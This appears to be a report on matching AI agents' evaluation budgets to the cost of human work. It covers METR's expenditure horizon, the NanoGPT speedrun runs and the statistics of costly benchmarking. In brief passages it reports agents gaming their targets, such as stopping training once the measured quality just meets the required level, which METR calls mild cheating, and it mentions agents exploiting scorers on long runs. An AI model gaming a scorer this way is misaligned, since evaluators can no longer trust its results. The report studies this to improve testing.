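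Epoch AI then made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, with larger budgets and varying harnesses. Counting the benchmark run, it solved five problems:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Raising the budget took the agent from two solved problems to five. Every success on the three additional problems cost more than $300, so the benchmark's limit would have stopped them all. The total cost also rose, from roughly $20,000 to over $220,000. The successful attempts account for at most $5,400 of that, and nearly all the rest went to failed attempts.

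Repeated attempts helped much less than the best-of-*k* formula would predict from the average success rate. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 14 of 192 attempts, or about 7%. If every attempt on every problem had had that chance of success, it would have solved about 13 problems at least once. It actually solved two problems on every attempt and failed all 172 attempts on the 63 problems that remained unsolved.

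The other three problems lie in between, and one attempt is a poor measure for such problems. An agent that succeeds one time in three has an 80% chance of at least one success in four attempts. According to *About FrontierMath* (2026), Epoch AI allows four attempts on a related benchmark of open problems, with a million output tokens for each.

Some of the problems proved solvable despite the failures at these budgets. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, counted 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came from a collection of over 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. Epoch AI gives no cost for these solutions, so it is unclear whether they resulted from a better model or more spending.

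### How these budgets compare with human cost

None of these budgets was based on the cost of human work. McFadyen and colleagues set theirs at 10 to 1,000 times the usual limits, based on the complexity of the tasks. Epoch AI could not have matched its $300 budget to human costs, because no person had solved any of the problems. At $150 an hour, $300 pays a mathematician for two hours, but Bloom chose problems whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal.

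Most of the other budgets are small in dollars, even when they are large in tokens. At $1.08 per million tokens, 10 million cost about $11 and 30 million cost $32. AISI's cyber runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. AISI estimates that The Last Ones, a cyber test that simulates an attack on a company network, would take a human expert about 20 hours, which would cost $3,000 at $150 an hour. McFadyen and colleagues list a cost of about $80 for runs on this test, less than 3% of the human cost.

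AISI comes closest to linking tokens with human effort. For 78 cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, it compared the time a skilled person needs with the fewest tokens any agent had used to succeed. Agents generally needed more tokens for tasks that take people longer, though with a lot of variation. AISI roughly estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week-long task.

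The $150 cost of an hour of human work buys 139 million tokens, enough for many attempts at an hour-long task if each costs as little as the cheapest successful one. The $6,000 cost of a 40-hour week buys 5.6 billion tokens, which may be enough for only a few such attempts at a week-long task. The estimate for long tasks is uncertain, because AISI also reports that token use grows in proportion to human time or more slowly, in which case a week-long task should need hundreds of millions of tokens rather than billions. These minimums all come from tasks that at least one agent solved, so they don't show how many tokens an agent would need on tasks that every agent has failed.

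## Where human spending overtakes agent spending

In the picture-sorting example, the agent leads at $5 and the human leads at $500, so the human overtakes the agent at some budget in between. METR found the same pattern with real people in 2024, when it built RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering tasks. Sixty-one experts made 71 attempts at the tasks, each lasting eight hours. When both sides had two hours, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. At eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead. With 32 hours in total, split across several attempts with only the best one counted, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent.

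The agents of 2024 are obsolete, so the hour at which the lead changed doesn't show what agents can do now. An hour of agent work also usually costs less than an hour of human work. RE-Bench also compares the two by dollars, but that comparison leaves out experiment compute, as METR notes in a footnote to a later study.

Leaving out the cost of processors usually favours the agent. Suppose a person costs $150 an hour, an agent uses $10 of tokens an hour, and each also uses $20 of processor time an hour. Counting only wages and tokens, the agent is fifteen times cheaper. With processor time included, the person costs $170 an hour and the agent $30, so the agent is less than six times cheaper.

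### The line that did not bend

Becker recalls that he and his colleagues expected the agents' scores on RE-Bench to level off quickly, because the models of the time seemed clumsy. They plotted the best score from *k* attempts (best-of-*k*) against *k*. The line seemed to flatten slightly between 12 and 20 attempts, but it stayed straight when they collected more data.

Becker doesn't think it matters much on RE-Bench that a single long attempt plateaus. The agent can usually see its score as it works, so a harness could pick the best of many short attempts with only the help a buyer could provide. He adds that the agents would look even better in a comparison of full costs.

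An agent's score can keep rising and still fall behind the experts' scores, which rose faster. A straight line on a graph can also hide a steep increase in cost. If the number of attempts is on a logarithmic scale, each doubling of attempts adds the same amount to the score, so each such gain costs twice as much as the one before. A commenter on Becker's post predicts that best-of-*k* will do somewhat worse than that.

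### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026, METR proposed using the point where the curves cross as a measure of an agent's ability. With $s_A(x)$ and $s_H(x)$ as the scores of the agent and the human after each has spent $x$, the expenditure horizon is

$$h = \max\{x : s_A(x) \ge s_H(x)\}$$

In the picture-sorting example, the human passes 70% at $200, while the agent is at between 70% and 72%. The horizon is therefore just over $200.

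A matched test at $50 would put the agent 30 points ahead, and one at $500 would put it 18 points behind, but neither would show where the lead changes. The horizon shows this, and the tester doesn't have to choose a target score first. But finding the horizon requires both curves over a wide range of spending, and it doesn't measure the size of the lead. An agent that leads by one point up to $200 has the same horizon as one that leads by forty points up to $200.

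If the agent never falls behind, there is no largest $x$, so there is no horizon. METR thinks that if this were true across frontier AI research, it would meet many definitions of automated AI research. Testers could then compare agents, as they do people, by the price of each unit of improvement. If the runs merely end before the curves cross, the tester learns only that the horizon is longer than the runs.

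If both sides start a task from the same program, an agent that never gets ahead has a horizon of $0, because the two are tied before either has spent anything. Curves that rise in steps may cross more than once. The formula uses the last crossing, so an agent may be behind at some budgets below its horizon.

### Why two runs are not worth two people

If an agent can improve a program more than a person can for $1,000, it seems that a second $1,000 run should double the gain. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain why it might not. They treat possible improvements as apples on a tree. A person can reach all of them, while an agent finds apples faster but can reach only the lowest share, $\lambda$. If people and agents find apples at rates $r_H$ and $r_A$, then after spending $x_H$ on people and $x_A$ on agents, the share of apples left is

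$$\lambda e^{-r_H x_H - r_A x_A} + (1-\lambda)e^{-r_H x_H}$$

For an invented case, let the agent reach 30% of the apples, with rates of 1 for the agent and 0.1 for the human per $1,000 spent:

| Money spent | Apples picked by the agent alone | Apples picked by the human alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 19% | 10% |
| $3,000 | 29% | 26% |
| $10,000 | 30% | 63% |

People begin to outperform agents at a budget of about $3,400. Spending a second $3,000 on a person's work adds 19 percentage points, while a second $3,000 agent run adds only 1.4 because the first run leaves few easy gains.

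A sensible buyer would stop the agent well before the horizon. Cunningham and Shetty show that the agent's last dollar buys as much as a human's when

$$e^{r_A x_A} = \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\left(\frac{r_A}{r_H} - 1\right)$$

Here that happens at about $1,350. A person would need about $2,510 to pick as many apples, so the agent saves the buyer roughly $1,160, which is about a third of the horizon.

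In the model, a horizon also depends on who worked on the program before. If other agents have already picked the low apples, a new agent will look weak, even if its abilities are the same. Cunningham and Shetty assume that an agent can never reach the high apples at any price, which is the point in dispute between Becker's view and a more pessimistic one. They are also unsure how much agents could add as of March 2026, putting it at about a week of professional work in one place and about a month in another.

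### What people pay for a 1% speed-up

METR tested the expenditure horizon on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible on eight powerful graphics processors. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. The score is clear, each attempt takes minutes to check, and progress has been steady.

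In an April note, METR (2026) found that four of the contest's first 77 records credited an AI agent alongside a human. One agent discovered that the program had been ignoring a setting for months. None of the four contributions was a deep idea, though recent human ones looked similar. The teams hadn't disclosed what their agents spent or how many attempts failed, so nobody could tell what the agents' work was worth.

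To draw the human curve, METR asked two prolific contributors how long they had spent on six of their records. The last column prices their answers at $150 an hour:

| Record | Speed-up | Hours | Cost per 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 0.7% | 25 | $5,400 |
| 38 | 0.3% | 16 | $8,000 |
| 43 | 1.3% | 5 | $580 |
| 46 | 2.0% | 40 | $3,000 |
| 53 | 2.4% | 28 | $1,750 |
| 58 | 3.1% | 28 | $1,350 |
| All six | 9.8% | 142 | $2,170 |

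Most of the hours went into ideas that failed. For record 34, one contributor explored for about 20 hours before finding anything promising, then needed only a few more to finish.

METR also had a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, estimate the effort behind every record from the code and the discussion around it. Its estimates came to 10 hours per 1%. On the six records in the table, the model underestimated the contributors' total by about 37%. For example, it estimated only about 7 hours for record 46, because the final change was small and the 40 hours of reading and testing had left little trace in the code. To correct for this, METR multiplied the estimates by 1.58, which gives about 16 hours, or $2,400, and rounded the result to $2,500.

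The corrected estimate agrees well with the interviews, but this isn't independent evidence, because the correction comes from the same six records. METR's 95% interval for the correction, 1.07 to 2.62, corresponds to a cost of $1,600 to $3,900 per 1%. One contributor also mentioned about 500 hours of thinking and chatting over the year, which METR left out. Spread over his 18 records, that adds 28 hours to each. If the other contributor had put in as much, the cost per 1% on these six records would be about $4,700.

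METR left out the humans' experiment compute because it was small. Each contributor had used roughly $3,000 to $4,000 of compute across all their records, and one said the bottleneck was ideas, not compute.

The cost of a 1% speed-up hardly changed while the training time fell from three minutes to a minute and a half, so METR drew the human curve as a straight line over this range. Earlier progress had cost much less, around $200 per 1%, because contributors were mostly importing known techniques. METR doubts that the later cost would stay the same over a wider range.

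### Up to $10,000 per agent

METR ran six agents, each using a different model and starting from record 78. Each agent could spend up to $10,000 over five days on tokens and experiments. It had continuous access to 32 graphics processors and could time its programs as often as it liked. The harness prompted it to continue when it declared itself finished too early.

Experiments made up about 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. The human contributors had mostly worked on a single processor and rented eight only for final tests. METR considers its harness inefficient in this respect.

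Timings vary from one training run to the next, so an agent that tries hundreds of versions and keeps the fastest will partly be selecting lucky runs. GPT-5.5 alone produced about 650 versions. METR therefore took every version reported as an improvement and timed it at least 40 more times. The gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, leaving them with horizons of $0. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest horizon, with a final speed-up of about 1.5%, while GPT-5.5's speed-up was about 1%.

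Cheaper experiments would not have changed these horizons much. Longer horizons would require better ideas. At $2,500 per 1%, a person would charge $3,750 for a 1.5% speed-up. If 1.5% is the most Opus 4.8 can achieve, its horizon can't exceed $3,750, even if its experiments are free.

Starting from record 78 may have made the agents look worse than they are, because that record already included work by other agents. METR had first tried starting from record 12, but discarded the results because the models recalled later records from their training. One wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements". None of the models showed knowledge of records after 78.

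Developers may also have trained their models on the contest itself, though neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has disclosed doing so. METR is inconsistent about how this would affect the results, warning in one place that the horizon would be too short and in another that the agent's abilities would look too good.

### What the maintainer would accept

METR asked the speedrun's maintainer to review the changes made by Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. He would accept about 70% of the ideas, but described most of them as "fiddling with knobs", less useful for other models than the more general changes people often make.

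His favourite was GPT-5.5's overhaul of how the program loads its data, worth about 0.4%. The agent had found the opportunity by studying step times in its own training logs. He also liked Opus 4.8's main improvement, a shorter training schedule that gave more of its steps to the final stage. He rejected changes that depended on the exact target, such as stopping as soon as the measured quality reached the required level. METR regards such changes as a mild form of cheating.

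The acceptable changes account for about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. Those changes alone give speed-ups of 0.9% and 0.5%, which would cost about $2,250 and $1,250 if a person did the work. If only acceptable work counts, the horizons are at most those amounts.

METR concludes that agents working alone have so far had minimal effect on the speedrun, since people have put in about 1,650 hours, worth $250,000. Opus 4.8's $3,300 is just over 1% of that. This comparison is harsh because it puts one run of one model against almost two years of work by 38 contributors. Even so, $3,300 buys only 22 hours of a person's time, less than either of Cunningham and Shetty's estimates.

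### How much depends on the human's price

METR recalculated the horizons with a lower and a higher human cost. At the horizon, the money spent equals the agent's speed-up multiplied by the human's price for 1%, so dividing by that price recovers the speed-up:

| Human cost per 1% | Opus 4.8, horizon | Opus 4.8, speed-up there | GPT-5.5, horizon | GPT-5.5, speed-up there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
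| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.32% | $2,300 | 0.92% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.44% | $9,400 | 0.94% |

Cutting the human cost from $2,500 to $1,000 makes Opus 4.8's horizon more than 27 times shorter. The speed-up at the crossing is stable between $2,500 and $10,000, where the agents have almost stopped improving, but it falls sharply at $1,000, although METR expected it to be fairly stable when the human price changes. The low end of the range from METR's correction, $1,600, lies between the $1,000 and $2,500 rows, so Opus 4.8's horizon could be much shorter than $3,300. The $14,400 in the bottom row is more than an agent could spend in any run, so METR presumably assumed that the agent would make no further progress after its money ran out.

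A cost-matched test would use these curves to give each agent a pass or fail. With a target gain of 1% and a human cost of $2,500, GPT-5.5 fails, because it had gained only 0.94% even after spending much more. Opus 4.8 probably passes. Their gains differ by less than half a percentage point, and each agent had only one run.

### Cheap or not at all

Cunningham (2026), in *Expenditure on Agents*, makes the broader claim that an agent can generally either do a task more cheaply than a person or not do it at all. If so, an agent that fails on a budget of a tenth of the human's cost will rarely succeed on the full amount, and cost-matching would change few scores.

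He prefers a weaker version that is easier to test, about elasticity, the percentage by which value rises when spending rises by 1%. In this version, an agent's elasticity is lower than a human's at every level of spending. Let $V = f(E)$ be the value a firm gets from spending $E$. The firm stops when another dollar brings in only a dollar of value, so $f'(E) = 1$ and the elasticity at that point is

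$$\varepsilon = f'(E)\,\frac{E}{V} = \frac{E}{V}$$

A firm spends $10 on agents for every $100 of value if the elasticity is 0.1, and $50 on people for the same value if the elasticity is 0.5. Agents can therefore be very useful even when a firm spends little on them.

Many of agents' measured successes are cheap, including most in METR's time-horizon tests. *Frontier LLM-based agents can overcome the ontology curation bottleneck for natural phenotypes* (2026) reports similarly low costs for turning descriptions of organisms' traits into a standard vocabulary. The two best models cost $0.26 and $0.43 per description, while human curators, at $100 an hour, would cost between $7.41 and $54.35. The agents therefore cost between 0.5% and 6% as much as the curators.

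But a test that stops every run at $9 can only record successes that cost $9 or less, even if the agent could do many more tasks for $100 each. So the share of successes that are cheap is weak evidence for Cunningham's claim unless the failed runs had large budgets.

Spending curves are better evidence. In 2025, with its evaluation of GPT-5, METR published a chart of the length of task each model could handle at each level of spending. By one reading of the chart, GPT-5 cost about $13 per hour of human work on tasks that take people 45 minutes, and about $120 per hour on two-hour tasks, which is roughly the price of a human engineer. By the same reading, OpenAI's o3 cost $350 per hour on tasks of an hour and a half, the longest it could handle, which is far more than a person costs. These models could evidently do some tasks only at or above the human price, contrary to the strict version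 of the claim.

The same reading supports the weaker version. GPT-5's cost rises from about $10 for the 45-minute task to $240 for the two-hour one. That is 24 times the cost for a task less than three times as long, whereas a person's cost would rise roughly in proportion to the length. But the prices for OpenAI's models were estimates and may be several times too high. Some models also waited until the end of their budgets to submit their answers, which makes success look more expensive than it needed to be.

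In the NanoGPT study, METR found that GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 kept improving as their spending rose into the thousands of dollars. But most of Opus 4.8's improvement came before the human overtook it. The table above implies that it gained only about 0.12 percentage points from $3,300 to the end of its run. So only a small part of the work Opus 4.8 can do requires spending more than the human price.

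### A tenth of the human's cost

Cunningham's claim is compatible with the evidence that larger budgets raise scores, including the UK AI Security Institute's results on mathematics and hacking, because most tests stop agents at a very small share of the human's cost.

Take 100 invented tasks that would each cost $450 in human labour. An agent can do 40 of them for less than $5, another 20 for between $5 and $45, and five more for between $45 and $450. It can't do the other 35 at any price. Cunningham's claim describes this agent well, since 60 of the 65 tasks it can do cost less than a tenth of the human's price. Yet its score depends a lot on the cap:

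| Cap per task | Share of the human's cost | Score |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 1% | 40% |
| $45 | 10% | 60% |
| $450 | 100% | 65% |

Raising the cap from $5 to $50, a tenth of the matched budget, adds 20 points to the score. Raising it from there to the full matched budget adds 5 more. If real agents are like this, a tester could stop at a tenth of the human's cost and lose little, but a cap of a few dollars would still understate much of what the agent can do. GPT-5.5's regular runs on WeirdML, at $2.60, cost less than 1% of a plausible human price.

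Epoch AI's Erdős problems fit the same pattern. GPT-6 Astra solved five problems instead of two when it could spend more than $300. But even its most expensive success, at $1,384, cost about the same as nine hours of a mathematician's time, which is probably less than a person would need to solve the problem.

The spending at which an agent stalls may also rise with each generation, because, as METR says in its survey of metrics, new models seem to make the biggest difference at high spending. There they reach scores that an earlier model could hardly have reached at any price. If new models only did the same work for less money, their curves would shift to the left. The NanoGPT runs show a similar pattern, in which GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real gains but their successors kept making them.

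### Models released since

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR's study left out the newer models Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The article suggests that Opus 5 might do better because, according to Anthropic, it wastes less effort on dead ends and needs 26% fewer steps on average. If that saving applied only to tokens, it would reduce the cost of a NanoGPT run by just 3% to 8%, since experiments account for most of the cost. Avoiding useless experiments would save more, and finding better ideas would lengthen the horizon most.

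In September 2026, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained version of the contest. During ten business days of testing before the model's release, METR used this and four other tasks to judge whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic. Two months later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's tests of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and concluded that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

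The horizons above are for agents working alone, but researchers mostly use agents as assistants. A person who knows when to hand work to an agent and when to take it back should do better than either would alone. METR has sketched a third spending curve for such teams but hasn't measured one. Measuring it would require an experiment comparing researchers with and without AI. METR also warns that people with AI tools have sometimes done worse than people without them.

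A developer's own records could show how much such teams gain, but outsiders see little of those records. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR a high degree of access, then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Even the people who saw that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways.

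## What matching costs the people who run the test

WeirdML has 17 scored tasks, and Ihle usually runs each one five times, so testing one model takes 85 runs. With a budget of $450 a run, the earlier estimate for a three-hour task, those runs could cost $38,250. At $9 a run, which is what Opus 4.7 cost as an agent, they cost $765.

An agent that stops early leaves some of the $38,250 unspent. But the tester must have the whole amount available before starting, and a harness that keeps the agent working will bring the bill closer to the full amount. Becker doesn't blame benchmark authors for choosing small budgets, since running many tasks many times quickly gets expensive.

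### Fewer runs for the same money

A tester with $38,250 can buy 4,250 runs at $9 or 85 runs at $450. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, the standard error of the success rate after $n$ runs is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With a fiftieth of the runs, the error is $\sqrt{50}$, or about seven, times larger. For a model that succeeds half the time, the two options compare like this:

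| | $9 a run | $450 a run |
|---|---|---|
| Runs per model | 4,250 | 85 |
| Standard error | 0.8 points | 5.4 points |
| Gap between two models needed to rule out chance (95% level) | 2 points | 15 points |

With 85 runs per model, the tester couldn't reliably tell a model that succeeds 50% of the time from one that succeeds 60% of the time.

The loss is smaller if the tester wants to know how a model does on this kind of task in general. Buying 4,250 runs gives 250 per task, which measures those 17 tasks very precisely but adds little information about others. In *WeirdML time horizons*, Ihle estimated his uncertainty by resampling whole tasks because runs on the same task are far from independent. Suppose a model's success rates on individual tasks vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 30 points. The standard error for such tasks in general is then 8.5 points with five runs per task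 and 7.3 points with 250. One run on each of 85 tasks would reduce it to 5.4 points and cost the same $38,250 as five runs on each of the 17. A tester who can write more tasks should do that before repeating runs, though every new task needs its own estimate of human hours.

Repeated runs are still necessary for measuring reliability. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) cites a result from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, in which an agent's success rate fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when it had to succeed in all eight runs. If the agent had a 60% chance of success on every task, it would pass all eight runs on fewer than 2% of them. It evidently succeeded almost every time on some tasks and only occasionally on others, which one run per task can't show.

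A tester can also learn more from each run by recording the score itself instead of only whether it met the target. With a target of 90%, programs that score 88% and 30% both count as failures. METR (2026) points out that continuous scores let testers detect a difference between models with fewer runs.

### What large studies already spend

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on nine agent benchmarks covering coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. A cost-matched test of a single model on WeirdML could cost nearly as much as all of those runs together.

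The researchers didn't run Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web, a set of 300 website tasks, because they estimated it would cost about $20,000. Hugging Face calculates that running the whole study eight times instead of once would have raised the bill to about $320,000.

PaperBench costs more per task. Hugging Face puts one pass through the benchmark's 20 papers at about $9,500, including grading. At the rough matched budget of $4,800 per paper from earlier in this report, one pass could cost $96,000 before grading. Matched budgets would make it even harder for academics, safety institutes and journalists to test leading agents independently. Hugging Face warns that these groups already run out of money before they run into technical obstacles.

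Mistakes also become more expensive. Kapoor and colleagues had to discard results they had already paid for because they discovered too late that one harness contained examples from the test. On three benchmarks, they found that agents had met an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of failed tasks. A tester should check the logs of a few $9 runs for such faults before paying for any $450 runs.

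### Expensive runs that scored no better

In the same study, a cheaper agent did at least as well as the most expensive one on eight of the nine benchmarks. On Online Mind2Web, an agent that cost $171 scored two points higher than one that cost $1,577. On GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, Hugging Face found that one agent answered 28.5% correctly for $2,828, while another answered 57.6% for $1,686.

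These examples don't refute Becker's claim that the same agent would do better with a larger budget, because they compare different agents. One agent can cost more than another simply because its tokens cost more. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, cost 150 times as much per input token as Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Kapoor and colleagues came closer to testing that when they raised the reasoning effort while keeping the model and harness the same. Accuracy fell or stayed the same in 21 of 36 cases, about what we would expect if the extra reasoning made no difference. But the extra spending was small. For Anthropic's models, the higher setting allowed 4,096 tokens of reasoning. The result suggests that a little more reasoning did not consistently help these 2025 models, but it doesn't show how they would have performed with $450.

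A tester may pay $38,250 for 85 runs at $450 each and get the same score that $765 would have produced. Doing a few of the $450 runs first would give some warning of this.

### Errors in the human estimate

Errors in the estimated human hours also change what the runs cost. Ihle's own guesses suggest that the models' predictions for WeirdML were three to eight times too high. If the hours used for the 85 runs are too high by the same factor, those runs should cost between about $4,800 and $12,750 instead of $38,250.

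The effect of an oversized budget on the score depends on the slope of the spending curve. If each doubling of the budget adds $g$ points, a budget $F$ times too large raises the score by $g\log_2 F$ points. At 5 points per doubling, as in AISI's example from cybersecurity, a budget eight times too large adds 15 points. If the agent's score has already plateaued, the extra budget raises the cost but not the score.

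A tester who budgets $450 for an estimated three hours of human work can check whether an overestimate would change the verdict by also running the agent at $150, which adds a third to the bill. If the agent passes at both budgets, the verdict holds even if the work takes a human only one hour. If it passes only at $450, the tester should report that the verdict depends on the three-hour estimate.

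### When token prices fall

Kapoor and colleagues note that the price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80% after its release. The same $450 then buys five times as many tokens. If the score rises by 5 points each time the number of tokens doubles, the price cut would raise it by about 12 points with no change to the model.

That rise is real for a buyer, who gets more work for the same money. Someone who wants to know whether models are getting better should remove it, either by keeping the number of tokens fixed or by applying the first test's prices to every later test. Economists use the second method when they compare incomes at constant prices.

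Both methods require the tester to record how many tokens the agent used and the date of the prices. Kapoor and colleagues used prices from 24 September 2025 and made them easy to update. If the tester has recorded fresh, cached and output tokens separately, anyone can reprice an old run. But repricing can't show what the agent would have done with five times as many tokens, because the run stopped at the old limit.

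The number of tokens allowed per task also affects how fast models appear to improve. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend in the length of cyber tasks that models can complete was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. If $450 bought more tokens every year, the trend across a series of matched tests would reflect both better models and cheaper tokens.

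Testers cannot always test the same model twice either. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model without notice but keep its name.

### Scores that bunch at the top

When agents can spend more, several may come close to the highest possible score. On the agentic variant of WeirdML, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 finished 0.4 points apart, not far below the best known result of about 92%. Such a result is useful for judging whether either model can do the work for what a person would cost, but it doesn't help in choosing the better one.

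In its survey of metrics, METR mentions a scale that spreads out high success rates, $-\log_{10}(1-p)$, which gives 1 for 90%, 2 for 99% and 3 for 99.9%. A model that succeeds 98% of the time scores 1.7 on this scale, and one that succeeds 99.5% of the time scores 2.3, because the first fails four times as often. But a tester needs many runs to measure such a difference. In 85 runs, the first model would fail between one and two times on average and the second less than once.

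Harder tasks would separate the agents, but they are expensive to run. A task that takes a person 40 hours has a matched budget of $6,000 at $150 an hour, so 85 runs on such tasks could cost $510,000. Two cheaper options are to report a second score at a small budget, where the agents still differ, or to compare what each agent spends to reach the same score.

On tasks that are still hard, a larger budget can make differences between models clearer. AISI found that the gap between newer and older models on its cyber tasks widened as the budget grew. When the budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of task that one recent model could complete 80% of the time went from about 40 minutes to about four hours.

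### Lucky winners

A large budget pays for many attempts, and the highest score among them is partly luck. Suppose an agent writes 50 versions of the picture-sorting program, each of which gets 80% right in the long run, and tests each version on a different set of 200 pictures. The best of the 50 will score about 86% on average, and the best of the first five about 83%.

The remedy is to test the winner again on new data and report only the new score. METR did this on the NanoGPT speedrun, even though it had already told its agents to confirm promising programs with eight timings. Timing an 86-second program forty times on eight processors takes less than eight processor-hours, or about $19 at $2.50 per processor-hour. Retesting all of GPT-5.5's roughly 650 versions would have cost over $12,000, so METR retested only those reported as progress and the three best from every $500 of spending.

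For tasks graded pass or fail, McFadyen and colleagues counted a model as able to solve a task only if it succeeded in at least two of five independent runs. A model with a 5% chance of solving a task by luck in each run has a 23% chance of solving it at least once in five runs, but only a 2% chance of solving it at least twice. At $450 a run, this check costs up to $2,250 per task.

Longer runs also give agents more opportunity to exploit the scorer, so testers should read the logs of successful runs before accepting the scores.

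### Reporting the whole curve

In his 2026 conference talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Noam Brown argues that a single score hides both what a model can do and trends that matter for safety. He proposes plotting performance against compute instead. AISI and McFadyen et al. recommend the same.

If the curve extends to $450, it includes the cost-matched score. A reader who thinks a person would charge only $150 can look up the score at that point instead, so the tester doesn't need to settle on one estimate of the human cost first. McFadyen and colleagues add that both ends of the curve matter for safety, because the high end indicates what well-funded actors could do with an agent and the low end indicates what people with little money could do.

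A tester can draw the curve without buying more tokens by saving the agent's best answer at several points during each $450 run. But scoring those answers may cost extra. Hugging Face puts grading on PaperBench at $66 per paper, so grading ten saved answers instead of one would add about $594, more than the roughly $400 cost of each o1 run.

METR cautions that an agent plans according to the budget it expects, so these saved answers can't replace separate short runs. An agent that expects to have $450 may spend the first $50 examining the pictures and building a reliable way to test its programs. At that point it has nothing to submit, so the curve shows its score at chance. If it had known it had only $50, it might have written a simple program straight away and scored 70%. A curve taken from long runs can therefore make the agent look worse at small budgets than it is.

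METR says it is unclear how large the difference is in practice. A tester could find out by doing one separate $50 run on each of the 17 tasks, for $850. Drawing the whole curve from separate runs at $5, $15, $50, $150 and $450 would cost $670 each time instead of $450, or about $57,000 for the full set.

### Stopping at a plateau

A tester could also stop raising the budget when the score stops rising, and so avoid paying for runs that add nothing. McFadyen and colleagues measure how fast a score $y$ is still rising at the highest budget $c$ with

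$$g = \frac{y(c) - y(c/2)}{\log_{10} 2}$$

and treat anything below one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens as weak growth. They had almost 24,000 runs. With only 85 runs, the rule is very sensitive to chance. One run that first succeeds in the second half of its budget raises the score by 1.2 points, which gives a slope of 3.9, so a single late success is enough to reject a plateau. If there are no late successes, the true share could still be as high as 3.5%.

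AISI is developing a related rule for setting a "minimum informative budget", which checks whether the set of tasks a model can solve at all stops growing as the budget increases. It is also working on ways to forecast the results of expensive runs from cheap ones. If the forecasts prove reliable, testers could avoid much of the cost of matching, but AISI still lists this as an open question.

### Matching only some of the tasks

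To reduce the bill, a tester can run all 17 tasks with a budget of $9 per run, then repeat six of them, chosen at random, at $450 per run. With five runs per task at each budget, this costs at most $14,265. The tester can then estimate the matched score by adding the average gain on the six tasks to the average score on all 17 at $9. If the agent scores 60% on the full set at $9 and gains 12 points on the sample, the estimate is 72%.

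Testing the larger budget on only a sample of tasks works well if most tasks gain by a similar amount. If the larger budget helps on only one of the 17 tasks, the sample has a 65% chance of missing it.

Choosing tasks by difficulty can make that problem worse. Hugging Face describes a method that makes agent benchmarks 2 to 3.5 times cheaper, without changing the ranking much, by keeping only the tasks on which earlier agents succeeded 30% to 70% of the time. But those earlier agents usually had small budgets. The method would remove the cyber tasks that AISI's agents solved only with large budgets, because the success rate on them was zero at smaller budgets. Those are the tasks on which a matched budget makes the most difference.

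A tester with many models could instead run them all on small budgets, then give only the leaders the budget that a human's work would cost. That also saves money, but the ranking can change as budgets grow. GPT-5.5 clearly led Opus 4.7 on the regular WeirdML, but that lead almost vanished when both ran as agents.

### Donated tokens

Becker proposes making it much easier for benchmark authors to get tokens. Developers already donate some. OpenAI gave Kapoor and colleagues credits to test its models, but the $20,000 run they skipped used an Anthropic model. A fair comparison needs donations from every developer, or money from someone else. Model credits also don't necessarily cover the compute for experiments, which was most of the cost of METR's NanoGPT runs.

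If the tester receives donated tokens, the agent's budget should still count them at list price, since a buyer would have to pay for them. The tester should also disclose the donation, because the donor has an interest in the result.

Groups that run tests can save money without a donor by sharing their logs. Hugging Face argues that developers, academics and auditors keep paying for overlapping tests because most of them publish only a final score. With the full log of a $450 run, another group could, without paying for the run again, look for cheating, recalculate the cost at different token prices or study how the agent used its budget. Kapoor and colleagues published all their logs, which contain 2.5 billion tokens of model calls.

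### What to publish with a matched score

Other people can check a matched score only if they know how the tester set the budget and what the agent did with it. For the picture-sorting task, an invented report might give these details:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Target score | 90% on hidden pictures |
| Human hours and their source | 3 hours without AI tools, estimated by the benchmark's author, no timed attempts |
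| Hourly cost | $150, including taxes, benefits and equipment |
| Budget | $450 per run for tokens and experiments, stated to the agent at the start |
| Token prices and date | $4 fresh input, $0.40 cached input and $20 output per million, on 1 October 2026 |
| Tokens used | 40, 110, 210, 300 and 405 million in five runs, with only the last reaching the budget |
| Experiment compute | 6 processor-hours per run at $2 an hour, or $12 |
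| Harness | Name and version, tools, rule for shortening the conversation, message that asks the agent to continue |
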